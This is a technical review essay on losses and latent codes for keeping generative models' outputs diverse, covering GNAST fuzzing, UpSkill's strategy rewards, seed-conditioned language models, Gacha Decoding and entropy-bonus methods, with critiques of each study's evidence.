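Cross-entropy reduces this mutation rate. Most of the unusual traces have only one string in the training set, so the one-hot argument applies, and the loss is lowest when the generator reproduces that string with certainty. As the generator approaches this, it finds fewer new traces. The training set then changes less from round to round, which gives the generator more time to memorise it. Adding noise to the codes slows this process, because the generator has to give the right string for a range of codes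 instead of one.

This differs from random drift, in which rare outputs disappear by chance. Farthest-first traversal is designed to keep rare outputs, so a generator that had memorised the training set could still produce thousands of different strings without finding a new trace. The 20-round rule would count that as lost diversity, although the generator would have lost only novelty over time. The phrase "preferred outputs" suggests that the strings also became less varied, but Joffe and Clark give no figures for this.

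### Did the outputs reveal their codes?

According to the mutual-information bound, a generator can't produce only a few different outputs if its codes can be recovered from those outputs. The code term might therefore have worked by making different codes lead to different program behaviour.

Joffe and Clark tested this for another reason. They wanted to choose a behaviour and get a string that triggers it. They fed 100 codes to a trained generator, ran the program on the strings it produced, and measured the cosine distance between each input code and the code of the resulting trace. The distance was consistently within 0.1 of 1, which is the average for unrelated codes, so the generator couldn't trigger the requested behaviour.

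The codes did influence the text of the strings. In another test, Joffe and Clark drew 10,000 random codes and generated strings from 100 that were close together and 100 that were far apart. They measured how many character sequences, from 1 to 10 characters long, the strings had in common. Their scores translate into the average number of strings, out of 100, that contained a given sequence:

| | Codes close together | Codes far apart |
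| --- | --- | --- |
| xmllint | 45 | 20 |
| cJSON | 34 | 9 |
| sparse | 5.1 | 1.2 |

So nearby codes gave similar strings, but the program's behaviour didn't match the codes. The program may have rejected many different strings in the same way. Cosine distance can also miss a relationship. If ẑ were always the input code z rotated by 90 degrees, the distance would be 1 even though z could be recovered exactly. But the code term requires ẑ to equal z, and it clearly didn't.

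The code term encourages variety only once the generator can make the trace follow the code. Until then, it favours less variety, because squared error penalises variance in ẑ just as it penalised variance in Lee and colleagues' images.

The generators in this test probably had a code term, because the same trained generators found crashes in sparse, and GNAST found none there without the term. This isn't certain, because the only loss Joffe and Clark list in their final settings is a "categorical cross-entropy loss". If the generators had no code term, the negative result doesn't apply to the combined loss, but then no evidence remains that the combined loss made codes recoverable.

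### A term that may have had no gradient

A more basic problem is that the code term, as described, shouldn't affect the generator's training at all. Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the loss. The input code z doesn't depend on the generator's weights, and the output code ẑ depends on them only through the characters the generator draws and the path the program then takes. A tiny change in the probabilities almost always leaves the drawn string unchanged, and therefore the trace and ẑ as well. The code term then acts like a constant added to the loss, which doesn't change its slope.

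This is an inference from the published description, which has no step for passing a gradient through the program. In Joffe and Clark's algorithm, the program runs only during the pass that generates strings, when the weights are fixed. To get such a gradient, *NEUZZ* (2018) trains a neural network to imitate the program's branching behaviour and uses that network's gradients to guide the search. Karamcheti, Mann and Rosenberg (2018) also trained a network to predict a program's behaviour from its input, and that network could supply gradients in the same way.

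The result with the code term alone fits this inference well. A generator without a gradient would never learn and would find new inputs only by chance, which is roughly what happened. But if the inference is correct, the combined loss should have performed the same as cross-entropy alone, and it apparently didn't.

The implementation may have contained a gradient path that the paper doesn't describe. For example, the generator could have had a second output that predicted the trace's code from its internal layers. It would push those layers to preserve information about the code. Such a design would fit Joffe and Clark's statement that the code term "aims to approximate" the program's semantics within the generator. It could also reduce collapse, since Joffe and Clark suspect that overly powerful generators learn to ignore their input and store the dataset.

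The term could also have had an effect without a gradient, through the learning schedule. Joffe and Clark mention trying different schedules. Some schedules reduce the learning rate when the loss stops improving, and a fluctuating extra term could trigger this earlier. Slower learning would then delay memorisation. GNAST seems to have no public code that would settle this, and no published replication.

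### Noise, slower learning and chance

If the code term did have a gradient, it may have helped by adding noise. Diversity also fell when the generator had too many filters, too little noise on its input or too little dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). All of these make it easier for the generator to memorise the training set, so a term that interferes with memorisation could preserve diversity even if it carried no useful information about the codes.

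The optimiser would strengthen this effect. GNAST's final setup used RMSProp, which divides each gradient by the typical size of recent ones. If the code term adds random gradients as large as those from cross-entropy, the typical size grows by a factor of √2, and cross-entropy's contribution to each step shrinks by about 30%. The generator would then memorise more slowly while its weights also moved at random. The modified fine-tuning losses discussed earlier similarly preserve variety by slowing training once the model is confident.

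Chance is a more serious concern for the diversity result than for the crashes. Joffe and Clark worked through dozens, perhaps hundreds, of configurations by trial and error, without a fixed time budget or performance measure. They don't report how many runs with cross-entropy alone lost their diversity, or when, and they don't tabulate diversity across repeated runs. The runs they compared may also have differed in another setting.

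These weaknesses are common in research on fuzzing. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) found that 17 of 32 papers didn't mention the number of trials, although results can vary dramatically between runs. In *SoK*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 later papers and found that many still ignored the advice on statistical tests. They also tried to reproduce the claims of eight papers but couldn't fully confirm them.

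### Experiments that could decide between the explanations

The quickest test is to compute the gradient of the code term with respect to the generator's weights, which takes one training step. If the gradient is zero, the term can't have worked by making the codes recoverable or by adding noise to the updates.

Three modified versions of GNAST could then distinguish between the remaining explanations. The first would shuffle the codes, comparing each output's trace with the code given to a different string. The second would replace the code term's gradient with random noise of the same size. The third would add the code term to the reported loss but block its gradient. The table shows whether each version should keep finding new traces.

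| How the code term works | Shuffled codes | Random gradient | Blocked gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It makes codes recoverable | no | no | no |
| It slows memorisation by adding noise | yes | yes | no |
| It changes the learning schedule through the loss value | yes | no | yes |

If the original result was due to chance, the combined loss and cross-entropy alone should perform about equally well over many runs.

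Another useful experiment would use cross-entropy alone and hold the mutation rate constant, for example by raising the sampling temperature whenever the generator changes fewer than five characters per string. If that also keeps producing new traces and finds crashes, the code term isn't necessary. A further experiment could replace farthest-first traversal with random selection to measure how much of the novelty comes from the choice of training data.

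Five runs per version may be too few to detect differences smaller than the original 5–0 split. In *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021), two fuzzers clearly outperformed a third after 10 trials but were level with it after 30. At 48 hours per run, ten runs each of the original loss, cross-entropy alone and the three modified versions would take 100 machine-days per program.

Counting new traces isn't enough to measure the outcome. *BeDivFuzz* (2022) uses Hill numbers, which ecologists developed to measure biodiversity, to calculate the effective number of program branches that a fuzzer exercises. If a fuzzer executes one branch 97 times and three others once each, a simple count gives four branches, but the Hill number based on entropy is 1.18. Reporting both measures for every run would show whether GNAST explores the program broadly or keeps finding minor variations on the same behaviour.

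### Later test generators that measure novelty

Reinforcement learning can train a generator on a program's behaviour without a derivative. It makes choices more likely if they led to a higher reward than expected and less likely if they led to a lower one, so any program can supply the reward. *HiFuzz* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to generate test programs for processors. One network chooses the overall structure of a test program, and another chooses the mix of instructions in each basic block, a short sequence of instructions without internal jumps. A rule-based generator then fills in valid instructions.

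The second network's novelty reward is one minus the cosine similarity between the new block's embedding and the nearest of several cluster centres, which represent earlier blocks. If the similarities to two centres are 0.9 and 0.3, the reward is 0.1. The centres are updated as new blocks arrive, so a kind of block that once earned a high reward earns less when the network repeats it. GNAST's code term compares an output only with its own input code, not with earlier outputs. HiFuzz doesn't train its embedding network during the search, so the generator can't raise the reward by changing how similarity is measured.

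In 24 hours on the Rocket processor, HiFuzz reached 49% more control-register states than Cascade, the best earlier fuzzer in the comparison, with fewer than half as many tests. The novelty reward alone raised coverage by 34% over a version without Wang and colleagues' two additions. The other addition, which shifts the reward towards parts of the processor that tests have rarely reached, raised it by 44%. Using both raised it by 52%, but the totals in the main comparison work out to only 42% over the same baseline. Each curve comes from a single run, so the novelty reward's exact contribution is uncertain. HiFuzz found 30 of the 60 planted bugs in a benchmark, and Cascade found 26.

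Rewards can also discourage useless variety, whereas latent recovery has no safeguard against it. According to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), CovRL-Fuzz rewards inputs that reach rarely covered parts of a program and penalises invalid ones.

Other systems select among a generator's outputs without changing its weights. *Hybrid Fuzzing with LLM-Guided Input Mutation and Semantic Feedback* (Lin, 2025) describes a system that embeds a program's output, error types and other signals from each run, and keeps an input if the embedding is far enough from those of all previous runs. In 72 hours, the system found 7, 9 and 6 bugs in three programs, compared with 5, 7 and 4 for an improved version of AFL. But it also used a language model to write new inputs, so the comparison doesn't show how much selecting for novelty contributed.

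Fuzzers based on language models also produce repeated outputs. *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing* (2025) measures the share of a model's responses that duplicate earlier ones, but it runs the models at temperature zero, so some of the repetition comes from decoding. *FunFuzz* (Rodríguez Béjar, Romera Paredes and Hernández-Ramos, 2026) runs several isolated searches with different instructions and occasionally exchanges the best inputs between them. It found more distinct compiler failures than earlier fuzzers based on language models. A model can also write a program that generates inputs, as *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) describes. Much of the variety then comes from running that program many times rather than from sampling the model.

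*Open-Ended Evolution for Minecraft Building Generation* (2022) describes the closest parallel to GNAST's loop. It searches for buildings whose autoencoder codes are far from those of earlier buildings. It then retrains the autoencoder with cross-entropy on the novel buildings and recalculates the codes of the whole archive, which changes what counts as novel in the next round. Like GNAST, it keeps an archive and retrains an encoder, but it searches directly for novel codes and doesn't require a generator to reproduce the code it was given. Replacing GNAST's code term with this kind of search would test whether latent recovery contributes anything beyond the pressure to find unusual behaviour.

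## Language models given a latent code or seed

GNAST had to learn from scratch how its codes should control its strings. A pretrained language model can already write many good answers to a prompt, so a code only has to select among them. The question is whether different codes give usefully different answers.

### Replies and captions that reveal their input

Early work on text made the input recoverable from the output, without using a latent code. Springer and colleagues cite dialogue systems by Jiwei Li and colleagues (2016) as an early use of objectives inspired by mutual information. A dialogue model trained for likelihood tends to answer "I don't know", which fits almost any question. An objective based on mutual information instead scores a reply by how much more likely it is after the given question than in general.

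Suppose "I don't know" has a probability of 0.10 after "Where did you grow up?" and 0.05 over all questions, while "In Leeds, by the canal" has a probability of 0.02 after that question and 0.0005 over all questions. Likelihood favours the first reply, but dividing each reply's probability after the question by its probability over all questions gives 2 for the first and 40 for the second. By Bayes' rule, the reply with the highest ratio also makes the question most probable.

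Captioning losses can reward captions that let a second model identify the image. If "a man on a street" fits 50 of 100 photographs, the second model picks the right one only 2% of the time, so a more specific caption earns a higher reward.

These objectives discourage generic text, which makes outputs more varied across inputs, but they don't require different outputs for the same input. A system that gives one specific reply to each question can get a perfect score, so varied answers to a single question need another source of variation, such as a latent code.

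### UpSkill's strategy numbers

Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, put the code in the prompt as plain text. Each question follows the words "Strategy 1", "Strategy 2" and so on up to 5, and the model learns to answer differently for each number. For a question x, a strategy z and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂, …, the mutual-information reward is

Σₜ log [ p(yₜ | x, z, earlier tokens) / p̄(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) ]

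where p̄ is the average of the token's probability over all five strategies. If a token has a probability of 0.5 under the chosen strategy and 0.2 on average, it adds ln 2.5 = 0.92. If the strategy number makes no difference, every token adds zero. The method needs no recogniser, because the model itself can compute the probabilities under the other four strategies.

The full reward for an answer is

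correctness + α · (mutual-information reward) − β · Σₜ log [ p̄(yₜ) / p_base(yₜ) ]

Correctness is usually 1 or 0. The last term is a KL penalty for moving away from the base model, and it serves the same purpose as the likelihood term in a combined loss. The penalty uses the average over strategies, so each strategy can specialise as long as the five together still resemble the base model.

Training uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward for several answers to the same prompt. When the reward depends only on correctness, training narrows the output because always giving the most likely answer scores best, as with the mismatch penalty in the 60/30/10 example.

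The mutual-information reward can overstate the mutual information because its formula gives all five strategies equal weight at every token, and so can count the same information repeatedly. An exact calculation would account for what the earlier tokens had already revealed about the strategy. Five equally likely strategies can provide at most ln 5 = 1.61 nats, but two Qwen runs ended with an average reward of 8.05. That is almost exactly 5 ln 5, so the code may also scale or cap the reward. On average, the formula gives at least the true mutual information, so a high reward doesn't guarantee that the answers reveal their strategies. The recogniser's bound, by contrast, gives at most the true amount.

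### An arithmetic test

Shah and colleagues first trained a tiny transformer on a puzzle in which it had to combine two of three given digits to produce the third. For example, 2, 3 and 6 can be solved as 2 × 3 = 6 or 6 ÷ 3 = 2. The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded and how often at least one of five attempts did, with one attempt per strategy.

| | One attempt | Any of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
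| Before reinforcement learning | 31.3% | 66.5% |
| Correctness only | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| Correctness and mutual information | 39.0% | 89.7% |
| Correctness and KL penalty | 90.8% | 94.0% |
| All three | 52.1% | 88.3% |

When rewarded for correctness alone, the model became nearly deterministic, so four more attempts did not help. Adding the mutual-information reward led the strategies to specialise in different operators. One strategy used only division and remainders, and it often failed but solved some puzzles that the others missed.

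But a small KL penalty without the mutual-information reward did better on both measures. In this case, staying close to a varied base model helped more than making the codes recoverable.

The mutual-information reward helped more after a shorter warm-up, which gave a weaker starting model. With a KL penalty and the best of three reward weights, the reward then raised the five-attempt score by an average of 3 points across four settings. This gain is probably overstated, because the best weight was chosen separately for each setting. With the stronger starting model, even the best weight lowered the score in all four settings.

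### Grade-school mathematics

The main experiment used 2,000 GSM8K problems for training and 500 for testing. Shah and colleagues trained small sets of additional weights for Qwen 2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows their best run for each combination of rewards.

| | Qwen: one answer | Any of five | Llama: one answer | Any of five | Distilled: one answer | Any of five |
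| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 53.4% | 86.0% | 77.0% | 90.4% | 31.2% | 70.4% |
| Correctness | 58.5% | 89.8% | 84.2% | 93.2% | 36.2% | 75.6% |
| Correctness and mutual information | 64.7% | 93.0% | 78.0% | 94.0% | 20.4% | 60.6% |
| Mutual information | 61.6% | 91.2% | 75.2% | 91.2% | 21.8% | 62.0% |
| Mutual information and KL penalty | 55.0% | 90.0% | 77.6% | 92.8% | 30.2% | 71.2% |

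Shah and colleagues report average gains for Qwen of 3.4 points in pass@k (the chance that at least one of k answers is correct) and 9.1 points in plurality@k (the chance that the most common answer is correct). The gains are for three runs that used both rewards, relative to two runs that used only the correctness reward.

The gains may come more from accuracy than from diversity. In the same runs, single-answer accuracy rose by 7.1 points, so the benefit of five answers over one shrank from 31.8 to 28.1 points. Higher plurality also means the answers agreed more often on the right result. The prompts differed too, because only the models trained with mutual information saw strategy numbers. A model trained for correctness and tested with the same five prefixes would have been a better control.

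Llama's results look more like a gain in diversity, but a small one. The best run with both rewards solved 94.0% of problems in five attempts, and the best run with correctness alone solved 93.2%, a difference of four problems. The run with both rewards was 6.2 points less accurate on single answers, and its plurality score was 81.6%, compared with 87.8% for the correctness-only run. It was the only one of four Llama configurations that trained successfully with both rewards.

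The distilled model got worse on every measure. Its failed runs often repeated a word or phrase endlessly. Shah and colleagues found that all three models commonly failed by producing a different kind of gibberish for each strategy, which maximizes the mutual-information reward. The correctness reward discourages gibberish, but once a model produces nothing else, no answer earns that reward and training has trouble recovering. The KL penalty prevented this collapse in the distilled model, although the main GSM8K runs didn't use it.

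Training Qwen with mutual information as the only reward, without any correct answers, raised its five-attempt score by 5.2 points. This run eventually collapsed as well, so Shah and colleagues used the last checkpoint before the collapse. Someone therefore still had to check the quality of the outputs, which the reward did not measure.

The strategies differed mostly in presentation. One Llama model's strategies included clean step-by-step solutions, long explanations and chaotic text that was right only 54.6% of the time. Some of a Qwen model's strategies used Spanish, Chinese and programming syntax. In Shah and colleagues' example about laundry, two strategies use the same calculation, but in one it is written as an equation.

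A reward based on embeddings, meant to favour differences in meaning, made training unstable. Using ten or twenty strategies didn't improve pass@k over training without the mutual-information reward, perhaps because many of these problems can be solved in only one or two ways.

### A lemma about mutual information and success

Shah and colleagues also prove a link between mutual information and pass@k. Let G be the share of the base model's failures in k attempts that the strategies eliminate, and I the mutual information between strategy and answer for a given question. Then

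1 − exp(−C₁η²I²) ≤ G ≤ 1 − exp(−C₂I)

C₁ depends on k, and C₂ depends on k and the accuracy of the best strategy. The constant η describes how strongly a change in the answers affects accuracy.

The proof assumes that the strategies, averaged together, have exactly the base model's distribution. If the base model answers a question correctly half the time, two attempts both fail with probability 0.25. If one strategy succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, the average is still 50%, but one attempt with each fails both times with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which is 64% lower. If both strategies succeed 50% of the time, the probability stays at 0.25, even if their answers look very different.

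The lemma rules out the second case by assuming that any change in a strategy's distribution of answers changes its accuracy by at least a proportional amount. A model that solves a problem equally well in English and Spanish violates this assumption, in which case η is zero and the lower bound does not guarantee any improvement. The lemma therefore assumes that the differences are useful, but justifying the reward would require showing this.

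The first assumption doesn't fit the main experiment either. Qwen's average accuracy rose well above the base model's, and because β was zero, nothing kept the strategies' average near the base distribution.

The upper bound is more defensible, because codes that don't affect the answers can't help. But the range between the bounds is often too wide to be informative. In the 90/10 example, if answers differ only in whether they're correct, the bounds are about 7% and 100%.

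### Labels for real differences in the training data

In *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025) give the code a meaning from the start by labeling each training answer with the method that produced it, then fine-tune with ordinary cross-entropy. Unlike a code drawn at random, an informative label lowers the best possible loss by exactly the mutual information between label and answer, so the model learns to use it without an extra loss term.

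They tested this on a number puzzle in which, for example, 10, 10, 4 and 6 must be combined to make 16. The training solutions came from two search methods, one that follows each approach to its end before trying another and one that explores several in parallel. A model trained on the mixture tended to choose the same method every time it tried a given puzzle, even when the data contained equal numbers of solutions from each. Training a separate model for each method and dividing the attempts equally between them raised the share of puzzles solved in 1,024 attempts by up to 8 percentage points. On puzzles that only one of the methods could usually solve, the gain was up to 20 points.

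Wu and colleagues also divided the training data into two groups at random. This sometimes helped, but less than dividing it by method.

Labels worked for longer reasoning too. Qwen2.5-7B learned from two teacher models' solutions, each starting with the teacher's name. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, 256 attempts divided equally between the two names succeeded as often as 1,024 attempts from a model trained without names. Unlabeled examples can be grouped by the gradients they produce, which recovered the teachers with an F1 score of 98.7%.

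### Random strings as seeds

Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, used codes with no meaning. They put a random string, or seed, before each training example and gave the model new seeds when generating. Their tasks have exact rules, so they could measure novelty directly as the number of distinct outputs that are valid and absent from the training data, divided by the number of samples. If 40 of 100 samples are valid and absent from the training data, but they include only 15 distinct outputs, the score is 0.15.

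In one task, the model has to name two children of the same parent in a fixed graph, followed by the parent. It never sees the graph, only examples of such triplets. In another task, it has to name three points that are all connected to each other. In the other two, it has to list connections that form a circle or a line when rearranged.

The experiments compared ordinary next-token training with training that predicts several tokens together. Each family triplet lists two children and then their parent, but the easiest way to generate one is to choose the parent first. During next-token training, the model is given both children before it has to predict the parent, so it can look up the parent they share. As a result, it doesn't learn to plan the parent in advance, and it has to learn which children go together pair by pair. With 100 parents and 50 children each, that means learning about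 250,000 pairs instead of 5,000 parent–child links.

Training Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter language model, to predict all tokens at once, without seeing the earlier ones, raised its novelty score nearly fivefold on the two graph tasks. Next-token models mostly failed by copying training examples. The likelihood of a text is the same whether calculated token by token or all at once, so next-token training should also succeed with enough data. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink as the training set grows. The gain was much smaller or absent in an 86-million-parameter transformer. On a news summarisation task, larger models became only slightly more diverse at the same quality.

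Separately, seeds made even greedy decoding produce varied and novel outputs, and longer seeds worked better. Without seeds, Gemma's novelty score was almost zero, even with sampling at a temperature above zero. Nagarajan and colleagues don't know why these meaningless strings help. The model may learn to use them because each seed belongs to a single training example, so memorising the pairs lowers the training loss. That would explain why seeds affect the output, but not why new seeds lead to valid new outputs.

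They suggest that a seed may let the model settle on one plan at the start, whereas temperature sampling makes it keep many plans open as it chooses each token. This explanation is speculative. The method also needs special training, and in the small transformer, its advantage over temperature sampling on the graph tasks depended on restricting sampling to the 50 most likely tokens.

Random text can affect a model that was not trained to use a seed. *Moir* (2026) reports that when the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B generated text without a prompt, over 52% of its outputs began with the same marker from its chat format. Adding a single random token at the start reduced the share of outputs with the most common opening to 0.66%. These figures cover only the openings, and the texts could still converge on a few topics.

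### Latent vectors for text

Vectors offer finer control than numbered strategies. In *Large Language Models as Innovators*, Bystroński, Hołysz and colleagues (2025) turned existing ideas into embeddings and averaged pairs of them in roughly equal parts. A small network converted each average into an input that Mistral 7B, with its weights unchanged, could put into words. The researchers kept only the ideas that GPT-4o judged to be relevant and highly original, and added them to the existing set.

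On a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, two rounds of this raised the average originality score from 4.148 to 4.160 and the number of distinct relevant ideas from 11.1 to 12.2. The category variety score fell slightly, from 11.53 to 11.47, and fell on three of the four tests overall. Adding ideas can't remove a category from a set, so the judge's scores must be noisy enough to hide such small effects. The averaged ideas may also tend to fall within existing categories, since each lies between two old ones.

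Other models, such as the latent diffusion model of Meshchaninov and colleagues, learn the latent space together with the generator. If the loss of the network that generates the latent vectors also trains the encoder, the encoder can make that network's task easy by shrinking all the vectors towards zero. Meshchaninov and colleagues prevent this with a warm-up period in which the encoder mostly learns to preserve information for the decoder. The warm-up comparison in the table uses a simpler version of the model.

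| | Word entropy within a text | Closeness to real text (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real text | 4.27 | 100 |
| No warm-up | 3.11 | 0.4 |
| Warm-up of 50,000 steps | 4.24 | 67.0 |
| Full method, encoder trained separately | 4.25 | 34.0 |
| Full method, encoder trained jointly | 4.25 | 89.1 |

Joint training made the text much more realistic but did not raise entropy compared with a separately trained encoder. Entropy also measures variety within each text, so we can't tell from these numbers whether different latent vectors produce texts about different things.

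The encoder learned better from squared error on a language model's internal states than from cross-entropy on the words, with closeness scores of 81.7 and 15.1 respectively before later tuning. As in other autoencoders, squared error doesn't have to average away variety here. It also lets similar texts have similar vectors, which makes the vectors easier to generate.

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Cola2*, avoid the shrinking problem differently. They block the gradient from the network that generates the vectors, so only the text losses and a KL term train the encoder. Their analysis divides the uncertainty about a text Y, given its context C, into

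H(Y|C) = I(Y;Z|C) + H(Y|C,Z)

The latent vectors Z carry part of the information, and the decoder has to supply the rest. Posterior collapse would reduce the part in Z to zero. Guo and colleagues train the decoder with intact, noisy and missing vectors so it can handle imperfect ones. The model averages 60.10 on eight benchmarks, but benchmark accuracy doesn't measure how much of the variety in its text comes from the vectors.

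### When a code helps

A capable model can turn random numbers into meaningful choices without further training. In *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model lists the decisions that shape an answer, such as a story's setting and narrator. It then lists several options for each decision, and a random number generator picks one. Later options depend on earlier picks, so a story set in ancient Rome may get a gladiator or a senator as its narrator.

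*String Seed of Thought* (2025) puts a random string in the prompt, one of several alternatives that have been compared with Gacha Decoding. For open-ended chat with Claude Opus 4.8, 256 answers with random strings were only as diverse as about seven from Gacha Decoding. A random string can contain more bits than a few picks from a list of options, so the amount of randomness isn't the limit. The model has to connect the randomness to a difference in meaning, and a list of options makes that connection explicit.

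The next table shows what happened when Geng and colleagues removed parts of the method. The numbers are Vendi scores for 128 answers per prompt, counting only answers with at least 95% of the average quality of ordinary sampling.

| | Chat | Stories | Image prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 10.61 | 10.08 | 8.21 |
| Model picks from its own list | 5.34 | 6.75 | 5.46 |
| Model decides without a list | 5.73 | 7.50 | 5.50 |
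| Decisions made independently | 7.96 | 8.40 | 8.09 |
| Random pick from a list of complete plans | 7.61 | 8.20 | 7.54 |

When the model picked from its own list, it favoured options near the middle, and diversity in chat fell by half. This fits Springer and colleagues' finding that asking instruction-tuned models to brainstorm first doesn't restore the diversity of their base models.

The method also works better with more capable models. Across five Qwen 3.5 models, the diversity of its outputs rose with the models' ability to follow instructions, while diversity under ordinary sampling fell for chat and image prompts. UpSkill's results are less clear. The weakest language model did worst, but in the arithmetic test the reward helped the weaker starting model and hurt the stronger one. A model needs to be good enough to have several workable answers, but a code can add little if the model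 already succeeds on nearly every problem.

These methods need a separate way to maintain quality. UpSkill can use correct answers and a KL penalty, while Wu and colleagues train on solutions that already work. Gacha Decoding relies on the model to list sensible options, and it is harder to check whether options are sensible for a story than for an arithmetic problem. It also needs several model calls per answer, so it reduces computation much less than it reduces the number of samples.

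## Losses that aim beyond the variety of the data

Most of the losses described so far are designed to recover variety that a generator lost in training. A more ambitious aim is to make its outputs more varied than the data. A generator that matches the true distribution exactly achieves only the first aim, and cross-entropy does not push it toward the second, because any departure from that distribution raises the loss.

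Such a generator can still produce new things. Suppose people draw ten animals in ten settings, all 100 combinations are equally common, and the training set contains only 60 of them. A generator that learns animals and settings separately will also draw the other 40. These combinations are absent from the training set but already part of the true distribution. Going beyond the true distribution takes a different loss or a different way of sampling. For example, a loss that penalises only the best of several outputs can make rare values more common than they are in the data.

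### The entropy wall

Farnia, Goli and Gohari (2026), in *Imaginative Generative AI*, treat both aims as one problem. Among all distributions with at least a chosen amount of variety, they look for the distribution Q that is closest to a reference. They do this by minimising

D(Q, reference) − λ · H(Q)

The first term, D, measures fidelity to the reference, which is either the training data or a pretrained generator. H is the spectral entropy (the logarithm of the Vendi score), which depends on how widely the outputs' embeddings spread. A larger λ gives more weight to variety.

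The entropy wall is the spectral entropy of the true data distribution. If the required entropy is below the wall, the data distribution meets the requirement, so adding variety can bring a narrow generator closer to the data. If it is above the wall, the data distribution doesn't meet the requirement, so the solution has to differ from it. Farnia and colleagues call the first case repair and the second imagination.

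The paper proves that repair is safe if D is the KL divergence from Q to the trained generator. Because entropy is concave, a mixture of two distributions that meet the minimum entropy requirement also meets it, so the set of such distributions is convex. If the requirement is below the wall, the set includes the data distribution. Repair replaces the generator with Q, the nearest distribution in the set. Moving to the nearest point in a convex set can't increase the distance to any member of the set, so Q is at least as close to the data as the original generator was.

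The proof doesn't cover likelihood training, because cross-entropy corresponds to the KL divergence from the data to Q, and the argument fails with the distributions in that order. Farnia and colleagues prove only that when the loss is cross-entropy minus λ · H(Q), a larger λ never lowers the entropy of the best solution.

### An example with three answers

If the possible outputs have unrelated embeddings, spectral entropy is the same as ordinary entropy. With the KL divergence to a trained generator p as the fidelity term, the solution is then

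q ∝ p^(1/(1+λ))

This is exactly what sampling at temperature 1 + λ gives. Suppose the true answers are split 60/30/10, but the generator gives 78/20/2.

| λ | A | B | C | Entropy (nats) | KL from data to Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 27% | 6% | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 3 | 47% | 33% | 19% | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| Very large | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.10 | 0.20 |

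The bonus restores the generator's lost diversity up to 0.90 nats, but beyond that it makes the generator's distribution flatter than the data's.

The repair is perfect here only because the generator was a sharpened copy of the data. If the generator had given 78% to B and 20% to A, then λ = 1 would produce the right entropy but the wrong split, 30/60/10. The KL divergence would still fall from 0.54 to 0.21, as the theorem guarantees. Like Wu and Farnia's reweighting, the method can't restore an answer that the generator never produces.

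An entropy bonus can also help cross-entropy, though without the guarantee. If the true split of answers is 60/30/10 but a small training sample happens to have a 78/20/2 split, cross-entropy with λ = 0.5 would give 65/26/9, which is much closer to the true split. But if the sample already matched the true split, the same bonus would give 51/32/17. Choosing λ therefore requires an estimate of the true distribution's entropy, and estimates from the training sample tend to be too low.

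A spectral entropy bonus has a different effect from raising the temperature when outputs resemble each other. Suppose two of three answers are paraphrases with the same embedding. A very high temperature gives each answer a third of the probability, so the paraphrases get two thirds together. A very large spectral bonus gives them half together, because it counts them as one answer.

### Tests of the entropy bonus

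In general, the solution multiplies an output's original probability by exp(λG), where G is larger for outputs whose embeddings lie in directions that Q rarely covers. Farnia and colleagues use G to steer each step of a trained diffusion model, without retraining it. Because G depends on the final distribution, which isn't known in advance, they estimate G from 2,048 images generated by the unmodified model and keep it fixed. Each new image is therefore independent of the others.

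This shortcut can overshoot. In the three-answer example, it changes the exponent to 1 − λ, so λ = 0.5 already reproduces the data and λ = 1 makes all answers equally common. When λ is above 1, the rarest answer becomes the most common. Image embeddings overlap, so the effect should be weaker in practice, but the same λ may still not produce the distribution the theory describes.

They first tested the method on artificial data with known probabilities. For a mixture of eight clusters, the KL divergence fell until the entropy reached the wall and then rose, as in the table above. They also compared their method with adding noise until the entropy was the same. Noise blurred every cluster equally, while their method filled the gaps between neighbouring clusters and joined them into a ring. They count this as an advantage because the added variety has structure. But filling gaps isn't always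 desirable. In the earlier example where the data contain only −1 and +1, a generator that filled the gap would produce 0.

The next table shows results for photographs of faces (CelebA-HQ) and of objects from 100 categories (ImageNet). Recall measures how much of the real data's variety the generated images cover. The last two columns give the distance between generated and real images in the embeddings of two networks, Inception and DINOv2. The entropy bonus also uses DINOv2 embeddings.

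| | Vendi score | Recall | Distance (Inception) | Distance (DINOv2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces, unmodified | 12.5 | 0.611 | 32.8 | 158.7 |
| Faces, λ = 1 | 14.3 | 0.649 | 31.0 | 151.0 |
| Faces, λ = 4 | 18.6 | 0.732 | 29.9 | 192.1 |
| Objects, unmodified | 7.7 | 0.598 | 9.0 | 118.3 |
| Objects, λ = 0.36 | 8.5 | 0.636 | 7.5 | 114.3 |
| Objects, λ = 1.2 | 10.5 | 0.696 | 5.9 | 123.0 |
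| Objects, λ = 2 | 12.2 | 0.727 | 6.4 | 143.5 |
| Objects, λ = 3 | 13.9 | 0.760 | 8.1 | 170.7 |
| Objects, CADS | 13.1 | 0.645 | 6.1 | 123.3 |

A small bonus improved every measure on both datasets, which is good evidence that the generators had lost some variety worth recovering. Larger bonuses increased variety further, but the two distances to the data were smallest at different settings.

CADS, an earlier method, adds noise to the class label while the model generates an image. It produced more variety than the entropy bonus at λ = 2, and its images were closer to real ones on both distances, although its recall was lower. The entropy bonus is therefore not clearly better in image quality or variety. Its advantage is that one can set it relative to the data's entropy.

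Farnia and colleagues also added the bonus to the training loss of a small adversarial network that generates handwritten digits. At the best settings, the error in how often each digit appeared fell by 37.1%, and a measure of distance from real digits fell by 40.1%, averaged over five runs. The test favours the bonus because the ten digits are almost equally common in the data, so pushing towards equal frequencies is correct. The researchers didn't test the likelihood version.

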